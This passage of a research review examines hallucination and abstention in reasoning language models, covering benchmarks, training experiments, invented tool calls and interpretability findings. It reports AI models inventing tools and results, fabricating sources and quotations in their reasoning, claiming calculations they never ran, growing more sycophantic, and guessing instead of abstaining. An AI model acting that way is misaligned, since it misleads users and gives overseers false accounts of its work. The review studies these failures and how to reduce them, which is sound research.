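In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, a set of 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and switched to a different grading model. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%. The change of questions probably explains little of the drop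 from 88% to 4% between two Google models released less than a year apart.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a lower figure for Carbon, 4.2%, and describes it as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Given the leaderboard's figures, that rate is probably Argon's. It is also a share of only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it isn't the chance that any given answer is false.

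For Carbon, the number of false answers can be worked out from two published scores. Its net score, the new name for the Omniscience Index, is 54. If R is the percentage of questions it got right, then

R − 0.11 × (100 − R) = 54

which gives an R of about 59. Carbon therefore answered about 5% of all questions wrongly. By coincidence, that is close to the figure in Voss's headline.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the same leaderboard, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Those wrong answers were about 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Carbon and Fable 5.1 are both reasoning models and rank first and third by net score, but when they lack an answer, Carbon usually abstains and Fable 5.1 usually guesses. Which is preferable depends on the user, since Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions but also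 17 more wrong ones.

A very low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model knows little. In September 2026, the leaderboard for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, ranked a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters first for lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate means the model declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. A model that small can't know much, so it probably declined most of the test.

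Artificial Analysis has also begun to count abstention in its main ranking of models, which should weaken the incentive to guess. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

### Long answers with sources

Short questions make scoring easy, but people often ask for explanations with supporting references. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models on such requests with 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. They instructed the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim, and a second language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

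For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge sampled up to five claims from each reply, looked up the cited sources and read them in full where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. The rate is therefore a share of checkable claims, and it leaves out cases where a model declines to make one. For programming, the judge marked a whole reply as a hallucination if it used any package or function that does not exist.

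The researchers ran three models with reasoning switched on and off. Without web search, the average rates across the four subjects were:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Reasoning helped both OpenAI models modestly, although GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in medicine, from 72.7% to 74.0%. DeepSeek's average hardly changed. With reasoning, its rate fell slightly in law, research and medicine but rose from 67.8% to 74.6% in programming.

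The differences between developers' models were larger than the effect of reasoning. Kimi K2, which the researchers ran only with reasoning, had a hallucination rate of 80.1%, far above GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. That comparison alone would suggest that reasoning models hallucinate much more, but comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2's reasoning mode would suggest the opposite.

More reasoning was not reliably better than a little. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that models which reason more write longer, more detailed replies, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. GPT-5.2 did cite more distinct sources at higher settings, 920 at high compared with 647 at none. But more claims alone would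 not raise the rate per claim. The extra claims would also have to be more likely to be wrong than the rest, perhaps because they are more specific.

These percentages include true statements attributed to the wrong source, so they don't measure how much of a reply is false. Most failures involved a real source that didn't support the claim. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a faulty reference for 28.1% of claims, and 73.8% of claims lacked support in the source. Web search cut faulty references to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims were still unsupported. The researchers think models see a paper's title repeated across the web but rarely see its details, so they can name the paper but have to guess what it says.

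On more than 120 claims from ten replies, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the reference was right, and about 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. This agreement is high enough to trust a 20-point gap between models, but a one-point gap like DeepSeek's could easily be noise.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions where abstaining was an obvious option. Some were about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, and others were about works the researchers had invented. The models abstained more readily on the invented works than on the real ones. The training text contains nothing about the invented works but may contain just enough about the real ones to prompt a guess.

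GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on, especially about obscure works, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. Reasoning can evidently help a model detect that it lacks a fact, but it doesn't do so in every model.

Results for stored knowledge also don't carry over to tasks in which the prompt supplies the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests whether models make false statements about a small artificial world for which the researchers have a complete record. On a hard subset of its grid-world tasks, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. o3 had the lowest rate of all, 15.5%, despite its worrying result on PersonQA, so a model that often guesses about obscure people may still read a description accurately.

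### Invented references

Newer models seem to have largely stopped inventing references in the situations where researchers first noticed the problem. The Russian news article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They chose 50 widely cited quirks of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

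Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in newer models after an average of about 16 months. The newest models almost never invented references. Three quirks had grown worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user.

HalluHard's results seem to conflict with this. Without web search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's research claims and 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's had a faulty reference. But HalluHard requires a citation for every factual claim, draws half of its research questions from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and counts errors in a reference's details as well as invented works. The Stanford researchers reused published prompts, which developers have had years to notice and train against, and their newest models came out after the HalluHard paper. Both results can be right if models have stopped inventing references on familiar requests but still do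 so when someone presses them for sources on an obscure subject.

### What comparisons between models can show

Reasoning models don't always confabulate more than other models. On PersonQA, o1 had a lower confabulation rate than two non-reasoning models from the same company. Rates also differ among reasoning models. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon had a far lower rate than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

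Explaining the differences is much harder because two models usually differ in size, training text, release date, the examples of good answers that developers showed them and how developers rewarded abstention. o3 may have guessed more than o1 because OpenAI used more reinforcement learning, or because OpenAI rewarded o3 for being helpful and paid less attention to whether it admitted ignorance. The PersonQA scores are consistent with both explanations.

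Age is a particular problem in this comparison. Most of the strongest models of late 2026 are reasoning models, so the available non-reasoning models tend to be older, smaller or cheaper. If the reasoning models do better, the reason may be two more years of work on hallucination. Comparing the average scores of all the reasoning and non-reasoning models on a leaderboard would not solve this, because the two groups would still differ in age and size.

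HalluHard removes most of these differences by switching reasoning on and off within one model. This comparison measures how writing a chain of thought affects the model's answers, but not how the training for reasoning affected them, because the model has had that training in both modes. If the training made the model more willing to guess, it could guess more in both modes, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the change. To detect it, researchers have to test the same model before and after the training.

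## Does training for reasoning weaken abstention?

Training a model to reason usually weakens abstention, at least on questions that have no answer. The trained model tends to answer such questions more often than the original did. But in one set of experiments, making "I don't know" the right reply to a tenth of the training problems more than reversed this weakening for most models. Researchers know much less about how the training affects questions that have an answer the model never learned.

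### Questions with no answer

A dog owner might say that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and ask how much to give. A careful reply would ask for the dog's weight, since the dose depends on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or leave unclear what the user wants. Others concern unsettled matters, or events so recent that the model's training text may be out of date. For maths and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

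The main measure is *abstention recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains. A caveat or a partial answer can count as abstaining, as can a plain "I don't know".

AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The first was Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1, and the second was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in maths and science, where reasoning models usually excel. The training had otherwise worked, since s1.1 was more accurate than the original Qwen model on problems that had answers.

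Both models learned to reason by *distillation* (imitating worked solutions from a stronger model), and neither had reinforcement learning of its own. The 24% figure therefore doesn't directly measure the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, although the models may have picked up habits that such rewards had taught the stronger one.

A second comparison does test training with rewards. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a copy after each stage of post-training, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies in order, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Training on example replies and then on human preferences raised abstention in most scenarios, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered it. The results at 70 billion parameters were consistent with this. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply in the first stage.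 The researchers suspect that the example replies included few such questions.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so this check doesn't show how well it judges reasoning models' replies. Errors that affected reasoning and non-reasoning models equally would tend to hide a real difference in abstention, but missing more of the reasoning models' abstentions would exaggerate it.

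Without changing the models' training, the researchers also cut off the chain of thought at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). With higher limits, s1.1 solved more problems, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of school maths questions and fell on another. The distilled Llama model followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers changed its reasoning-effort setting.

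Both reasoning and ordinary models also abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention, when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) described the situations that call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this cures the underlying weakness, but it means the models could handle more of these questions than they did by default. The models' chains of thought also often contained doubts that their final answers left out.

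### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all meant to be solvable. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. As is standard, that reply received no reward.

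Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and on 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all of the researchers' three tests, one of which contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Training on maths alone had therefore made the models more likely to answer questions unrelated to maths.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

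| Test | Solvable problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstention on unanswerable competition maths | 2% | 90% |
| Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on solvable school maths | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on solvable competition maths (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the maths tests at a 10% share and learned to abstain only at 30%.

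Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The 99% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the tests of accuracy on answerable questions covered maths and some physics but no ordinary facts. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to everything except well-formed maths problems would also score very highly on the question about aliens, and it might decline to answer simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

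The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as abstaining, so a model that pointed out the missing number and asked for it got no credit. A change in wording could therefore explain some of the fall in abstention after training, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Inventing tools

Many models can call *tools*, outside programs such as a clock or a weather service. A model without a clock has no access to the current time and should say so. It might instead produce a fake call to a clock program and report a made-up time.

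Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Reasoning Trap* with 296 requests that each needed a particular tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. As the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on school maths, it invented or misused tools increasingly often, even though the training problems involved no tools.

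To test whether reasoning itself mattered, the researchers trained the same model on a tool-use task in two ways. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
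| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues infer that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. Their comparison is the closest this literature has to a controlled test of reasoning. But the version that reasoned also learned the task far better, and the task rewarded calling tools. It may have invented more tools because it had learned a stronger tendency to call them. Comparing the two versions at the same training score would help separate these explanations.

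Distillation also had a large effect. When no tool was available, a version of Qwen2.5-7B distilled from R1 invented one in 74.3% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the instruction-tuned model. Switching on thinking mode in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, had a smaller effect. With no tool available, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is only about four more requests out of 296 and could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is much less likely to be chance.

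Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies over invented ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool-use task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Does shorter reasoning restore abstention?

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, several of them newer. The questions came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, which includes school maths problems with one quantity removed. Every prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so.

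Even with that warning, all seven models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at correctly answering the answerable ones. Six had instruction-tuned counterparts, which as a group showed the opposite pattern, although four of the six pairs accounted for that result. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to training for reasoning, but two versions of a released model can also differ in other parts of their post-training.

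The seven models also abstained less reliably than 83 human participants. The participants had an easier task in one respect, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to indicate without being prompted that something was missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that the models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought and then carried on. They designed a reward, called SURE, to discourage this:

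reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains on an unanswerable question, and 0 otherwise. The chain has n sentences, and the model first identifies the missing information in sentence k. Suppose k is 10, n is 40, and the model abstains at the end. The reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40, or about 0.63. If the model had abstained after 12 sentences, the reward would have been about 0.92, and if it had guessed after all 40, about 0.13.

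The researchers trained four models with this reward and, for comparison, with two simpler ones. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

| Reward | Average chain on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 tokens | −0.02 |
| Accuracy with a penalty for length | 243 tokens | −0.09 |
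| SURE | 591 tokens | −0.03 |

All three rewards raised abstention. The paper's summary reports an average gain of 14.7% from SURE, and its results section reports an average increase of 0.175 in abstention recall.

The accuracy-only reward shortened the reasoning chains by only 7%, yet the models still learned to abstain more. All three rewards gave credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, so shorter reasoning may save computing time without being the reason abstention improved. To test the effect of brevity alone, the researchers would have needed a reward that shortened the reasoning without crediting abstention.

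### Evidence that the training recipe matters

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a more favourable result for some reasoning models. They used factual questions that do have answers, from SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA, and grouped models by how developers had taught them to reason. Some developers had used worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, and others only one of the two. The table gives a selection of the results, as the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

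| Training for reasoning | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Examples only | R1 Distill Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
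| Examples only | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models with the full training improved on both tests, while most of the others lost accuracy on at least one. The distilled Llama 70B model did badly on AbstentionBench, so part of that benchmark's poor results comes from a training method that also does poorly on these two tests. DeepSeek-R1 itself may not show the same 24% drop.

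However, a model can become more accurate while abstaining less, as o3 did compared with o1 on PersonQA, so accuracy gains like R1's don't rule out weaker abstention. Lower accuracy doesn't always mean more made-up answers either, because some chains of thought repeat themselves until the model reaches its token limit.

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which is more relevant to abstention. They asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training. The gap widened by 0.015 to 0.073 for three models that had only one stage of it. They didn't test whether better calibration led to more abstention, and they reported calibration for only one model with the full training.

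A further analysis tried to estimate a model's uncertainty from its internal activity, but its results are hard to trust. Nine of its ten figures are identical to the models' accuracy scores on TriviaQA, and one of them, 15.5%, would be far worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no task. The figures seem to have been copied by mistake.

The comparison is also less controlled than it seems. The researchers used models that other people had already trained, with different data and settings. One of the four favourable pairs, Qwen3-32B, is a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it doesn't test the effect of training. The researchers acknowledge that a proper study would require them to train the models themselves.

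Other tests suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that hallucination rose on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning and after distillation, and suggests that rewards based only on the final answer may be responsible. Such disagreement would be expected if the training recipe, the test and the definition of hallucination all affect the result.

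Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a comparison showing that one specific change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable on facts, and found none. The trade-off is therefore unproven, but it may still exist. Results like those of Shi and colleagues don't settle the question, because abstaining on a maths problem with a missing number isn't a measure of factual accuracy.

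### Is missing credit the common cause?

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that a lack of credit for abstention links several failures that researchers have treated as separate. In one, models make up tools. Another comes from experiments in which a program flags sensitive passages in a model's reply. Large models reword those passages, while small ones cut so much that the text becomes useless. Ravikumar adds a theorem showing that a system that answers every question and treats rephrased questions consistently must give infinitely many false answers on some classes of problem. The way to avoid this is, in effect, to compute when to say "I don't know".

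Ravikumar claims that these failures call for the same remedy, an ability to abstain when confidence is too low, but not that they have one mechanism or that the theorem applies directly to today's language models. Ravikumar writes that a single method would refute this claim if it fixed all three failures (the invented tools, the over-cutting by small models and the drop on AbstentionBench) without any form of abstention.

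That condition is too demanding to be useful. The three problems are so different that no single method is likely to fix them all, whether or not missing credit causes them. Two of the three are failures to abstain, so almost anything that fixed them could count as abstention. The over-cutting also fits the argument poorly, because those small models seem to lack skill at rewriting rather than permission to decline.

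Experiments that vary the credit for abstaining are more informative, and they support the core of the argument. Abstention collapsed in Shi and colleagues' models when "I don't know" never received credit, and recovered in most of them when it sometimes did. But the researchers also changed the training problems at the same time, adding unanswerable questions for the first time.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied only the reward for abstaining. In one of their experiments, a small model solved school maths problems and could collect a fixed reward for saying "I don't know" to any of them. At the start, about 70% of its attempted answers were right, so by the break-even rule it should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a right answer. No run with a reward below that level collapsed into abstaining. When the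 reward was well above it, the models abstained on at least four-fifths of the problems, including many they could have solved. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Missing credit for abstention can't be the whole explanation, though. Yin and colleagues used the same reward for both of their tool-use models, yet the one that reasoned invented tools more than twice as often. In Tülu, abstention on questions with missing context fell before training used any verifiable reward. Training examples that never show a model abstaining can evidently do some of the same damage.

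Yu and colleagues give a middling grade to the idea that rewards favour answering over abstaining. Existing findings are compatible with it, but few experiments have tested it directly. They want a test that starts several training runs from the same model, randomly assigns each a different reward, holds everything else fixed and repeats the runs to rule out chance.

Ravikumar separately claims that the problem can't be fully solved unless the main benchmarks start to credit abstention, but would withdraw this claim if post-training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues' best model already comes fairly close, with error rates of 1%, 10% and 15% on its three tests, but nobody has checked how often it abstains on factual questions it could answer.

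### Unanswerable and unlearned

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions that nobody could answer from the prompt, such as "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells some. How many are left?" Any careful reader can see that a number is missing, so a model has to examine the prompt to know that it should abstain. "When was the baker born?" is different because it may have an answer that the model never learned. Nothing in the wording shows whether the model knows the answer, so it has to judge its own memory.

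Ravikumar calls these environment-level and model-level unanswerability. The environment-level kind is much easier to test, because the right response is the same for every model. Whether a model should abstain when asked for the baker's birthday depends on what that model has stored, and Ravikumar regards designing a benchmark for model-level unanswerability as an open problem.

The altered maths problems, the missing tools and most of the scenarios in AbstentionBench are unanswerable cases. AbstentionBench comes closest to testing unlearned facts with its questions whose answers changed after the models' training ended, but wording that asks about recent events can signal that a model's information may be old. Yao and colleagues did use ordinary facts that a model might not have learned, but they counted correct answers, not abstentions.

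Models in the HalluHard tests abstained more readily on invented works than on obscure real ones, so skill at abstaining in the first case may not carry over to the second. Training for reasoning doesn't prevent a model from abstaining when it lacks a fact, as Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate shows.

Even so, some evidence suggests that training for reasoning could weaken abstention. Maths training made models more likely to make up tools and to answer impossible factual questions, so a habit of answering can spread well beyond maths, plausibly to questions about people's birthdays. Researchers could test this by finding real facts that a model gets wrong in many attempts, training copies of the model to reason with and without credit for abstaining, and counting how often each copy invents an answer when asked for those facts.

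## What happens in the chain of thought when the fact is missing?

When a reasoning model lacks a fact, its chain of thought often starts with a tentative guess and ends with the same guess stated as fact. In between, the model repeats the guess and makes up support for it. Models have internal signals that partly track whether a name is familiar or a question has an answer, but these signals often fail to stop the model from answering. More thinking can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact the model never learned, and in several models it mainly adds wrong answers.

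### How a guess becomes an answer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) includes complete chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI. In one example, the model had to say when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. It was told to answer only if it was sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". The correct year is 1993.

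At low reasoning effort, the model wrote a few lines. It tried 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and abstained. At high effort, it wrote more than a page and answered 2005.

In the longer chain, the model also began by indicating that it lacked the fact. It wrote that it had no internet access and tried 2008 and 2004, each with a question mark. It then wrote, falsely, that the AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001. This error ruled out the correct answer, because the model then considered only years after 2001. The model even placed Allen Newell, who died in 1992, in that first group.

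Next, the model produced evidence for its guess. It wrote that Mylopoulos had become a Fellow "maybe in 2005", and then that it recalled reading a sentence saying so, which it put in quotation marks. It supposed that his CV might list the award under 2005 and immediately treated this as confirmation. Later it cited the AAAI's own list for 2005, including the wording of his entry. The model couldn't look at either document, so it was checking the year against material it had made up to fit that year.

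The model repeatedly expressed doubt and tried again to recall the year, arriving at 2005 each time. Near the end it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005". Its reply to the user gave only the year and left out the doubts, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with AbstentionBench.

A false premise can also spoil otherwise sound reasoning. Another question was about the main villain of the game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the game in question is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, correctly subtracted ten years and arrived at a different game from 2014. It then made up a plot for that game about an alien vessel called the Ark, attributed the plot to Wikipedia and chose the Ark as the villain. Checking the subtraction would not have revealed the mistake, because the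 starting date was wrong.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked about the size of a bail bond set in Florida in 2006. The model had no search tool, but its thought summary cited CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents as all giving the figure as $2 million. The actual bond was $3,000.

Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. They chose these examples by hand, but they also measured where the wrong answer first appeared in a chain. On SimpleQA, it appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort.

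gpt-oss-20b's wrong answer appeared 17% of the way through the chain at high effort, compared with 46% at lower effort. The researchers describe this as appearing earlier, which is true only as a share of the chain. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer came after roughly three times as much text. More than four-fifths of the high-effort chain followed the wrong answer, a much larger share than at lower effort.

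A chain of thought is also an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its internal activity. The Mylopoulos chain shows how the model built its written case for 2005, but something else may have made it choose that year.

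### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Some models have an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many signals, each of which tends to respond to one kind of input.

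The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The film title *12 Angry Men* activated the known-name signal, while the invented *20 Angry Men* activated the unknown-name signal.

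To test whether these signals affect a model's behavior, the researchers changed their strength and asked 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name signal made the smallest model decline nearly every time. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up details about a player who doesn't exist.

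These pushes were about twice as strong as the model's normal activity at that point, so they mostly show what the signals can do rather than their usual role. A better test of that role altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name signal, and the model then declined to answer far less often. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because one circuit, a group of connected signals, pushes it to reply that it has too little information. When a question names a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a known-name signal suppresses that circuit and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't trigger the suppression, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-answer signals, the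 model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

This mechanism can fail because it responds to the name rather than to the particular fact needed. If a model recognises a person but hasn't stored their birthday, the familiar name can still switch off the default refusal, and the model then produces the most plausible answer it can. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher.

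This could explain why the models in the HalluHard tests abstained more readily on invented works than on obscure real ones. It may also apply to the Mylopoulos case, since gpt-oss-20b had clearly stored something about his career.

A model can recognise a name and still have stored false information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a model that, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the recognition signals still affected the model's answers about this false fact.

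Neither set of experiments involved a long chain of thought, so they don't show how the recognition signal changes over thousands of words of reasoning. For example, they don't test whether a model's own repeated text might make a guess look familiar. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

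### Detecting a missing number and answering anyway

More direct evidence comes from testing reasoning models on questions that nobody could answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small open reasoning models competition maths problems that were unsolvable as written, mostly because information was missing or unclear. In the prompt, they told the models to assume nothing and to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

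When a fact was missing, the models abstained, made it up, or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, which the researchers call *cognitive fixation*. In a problem about an appliance sold in three payments of $29.98, for instance, a model made up a shipping charge of $9.99. Models that reached the token limit had often noted that something was missing.

To test whether the models had detected the flaw, the researchers interrupted chains that had either led to a made-up answer or never finished, and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that never finished, the model wrote "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. It did so less often in chains that had led to a made-up answer. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But asking for this explanation reveals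 that the problem is flawed, so a correct one doesn't show that the model would have noticed the flaw by itself.

The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. The probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. Some of this accuracy may come from doubts the model had already written down, because the probe reads activity from the chain of thought.

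"Err knowingly" slightly overstates the result, because the models often detected the problem only weakly. When the researchers interrupted a chain that would end in an error, the model chose "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, than in chains that ended in abstention.

The probe made a remedy possible. While a model reasoned, the probe estimated at regular points whether the question was unanswerable. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system inserted a strict instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if any step relied on missing information, and it could also end the reasoning early. The model itself needed no further training. These are the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, as percentages before and after the intervention:

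| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Never finished | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17 → 61 | 28 → 16 | 55 → 23 | 62 → 61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 → 74 | 25 → 15 | 54 → 11 | 70 → 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 → 74 | 25 → 16 | 38 → 10 | 70 → 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 → 75 | 17 → 12 | 36 → 12 | 61 → 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 → 78 | 18 → 10 | 28 → 12 | 67 → 65 |

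Abstention rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, but most of the increase came from chains that would otherwise have run on without an answer. Made-up answers fell by between a quarter and a half, so the rise in abstention overstates how well the remedy works against confabulation. On an easier set of school maths problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still made up answers to 41% of the unanswerable questions, down from 53%.

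Stopping the reasoning early without the instruction made confabulation worse. The share of made-up answers rose from 28% to 33% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B. Cutting a chain short evidently forces the model to give a final response, and without a reminder that it can abstain, it may guess. The instruction alone accounted for more of the gain in abstention. But it was much stricter than the original prompt, so putting it at the start of every question might produce some of the same effect.

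### Reaching facts that are already stored

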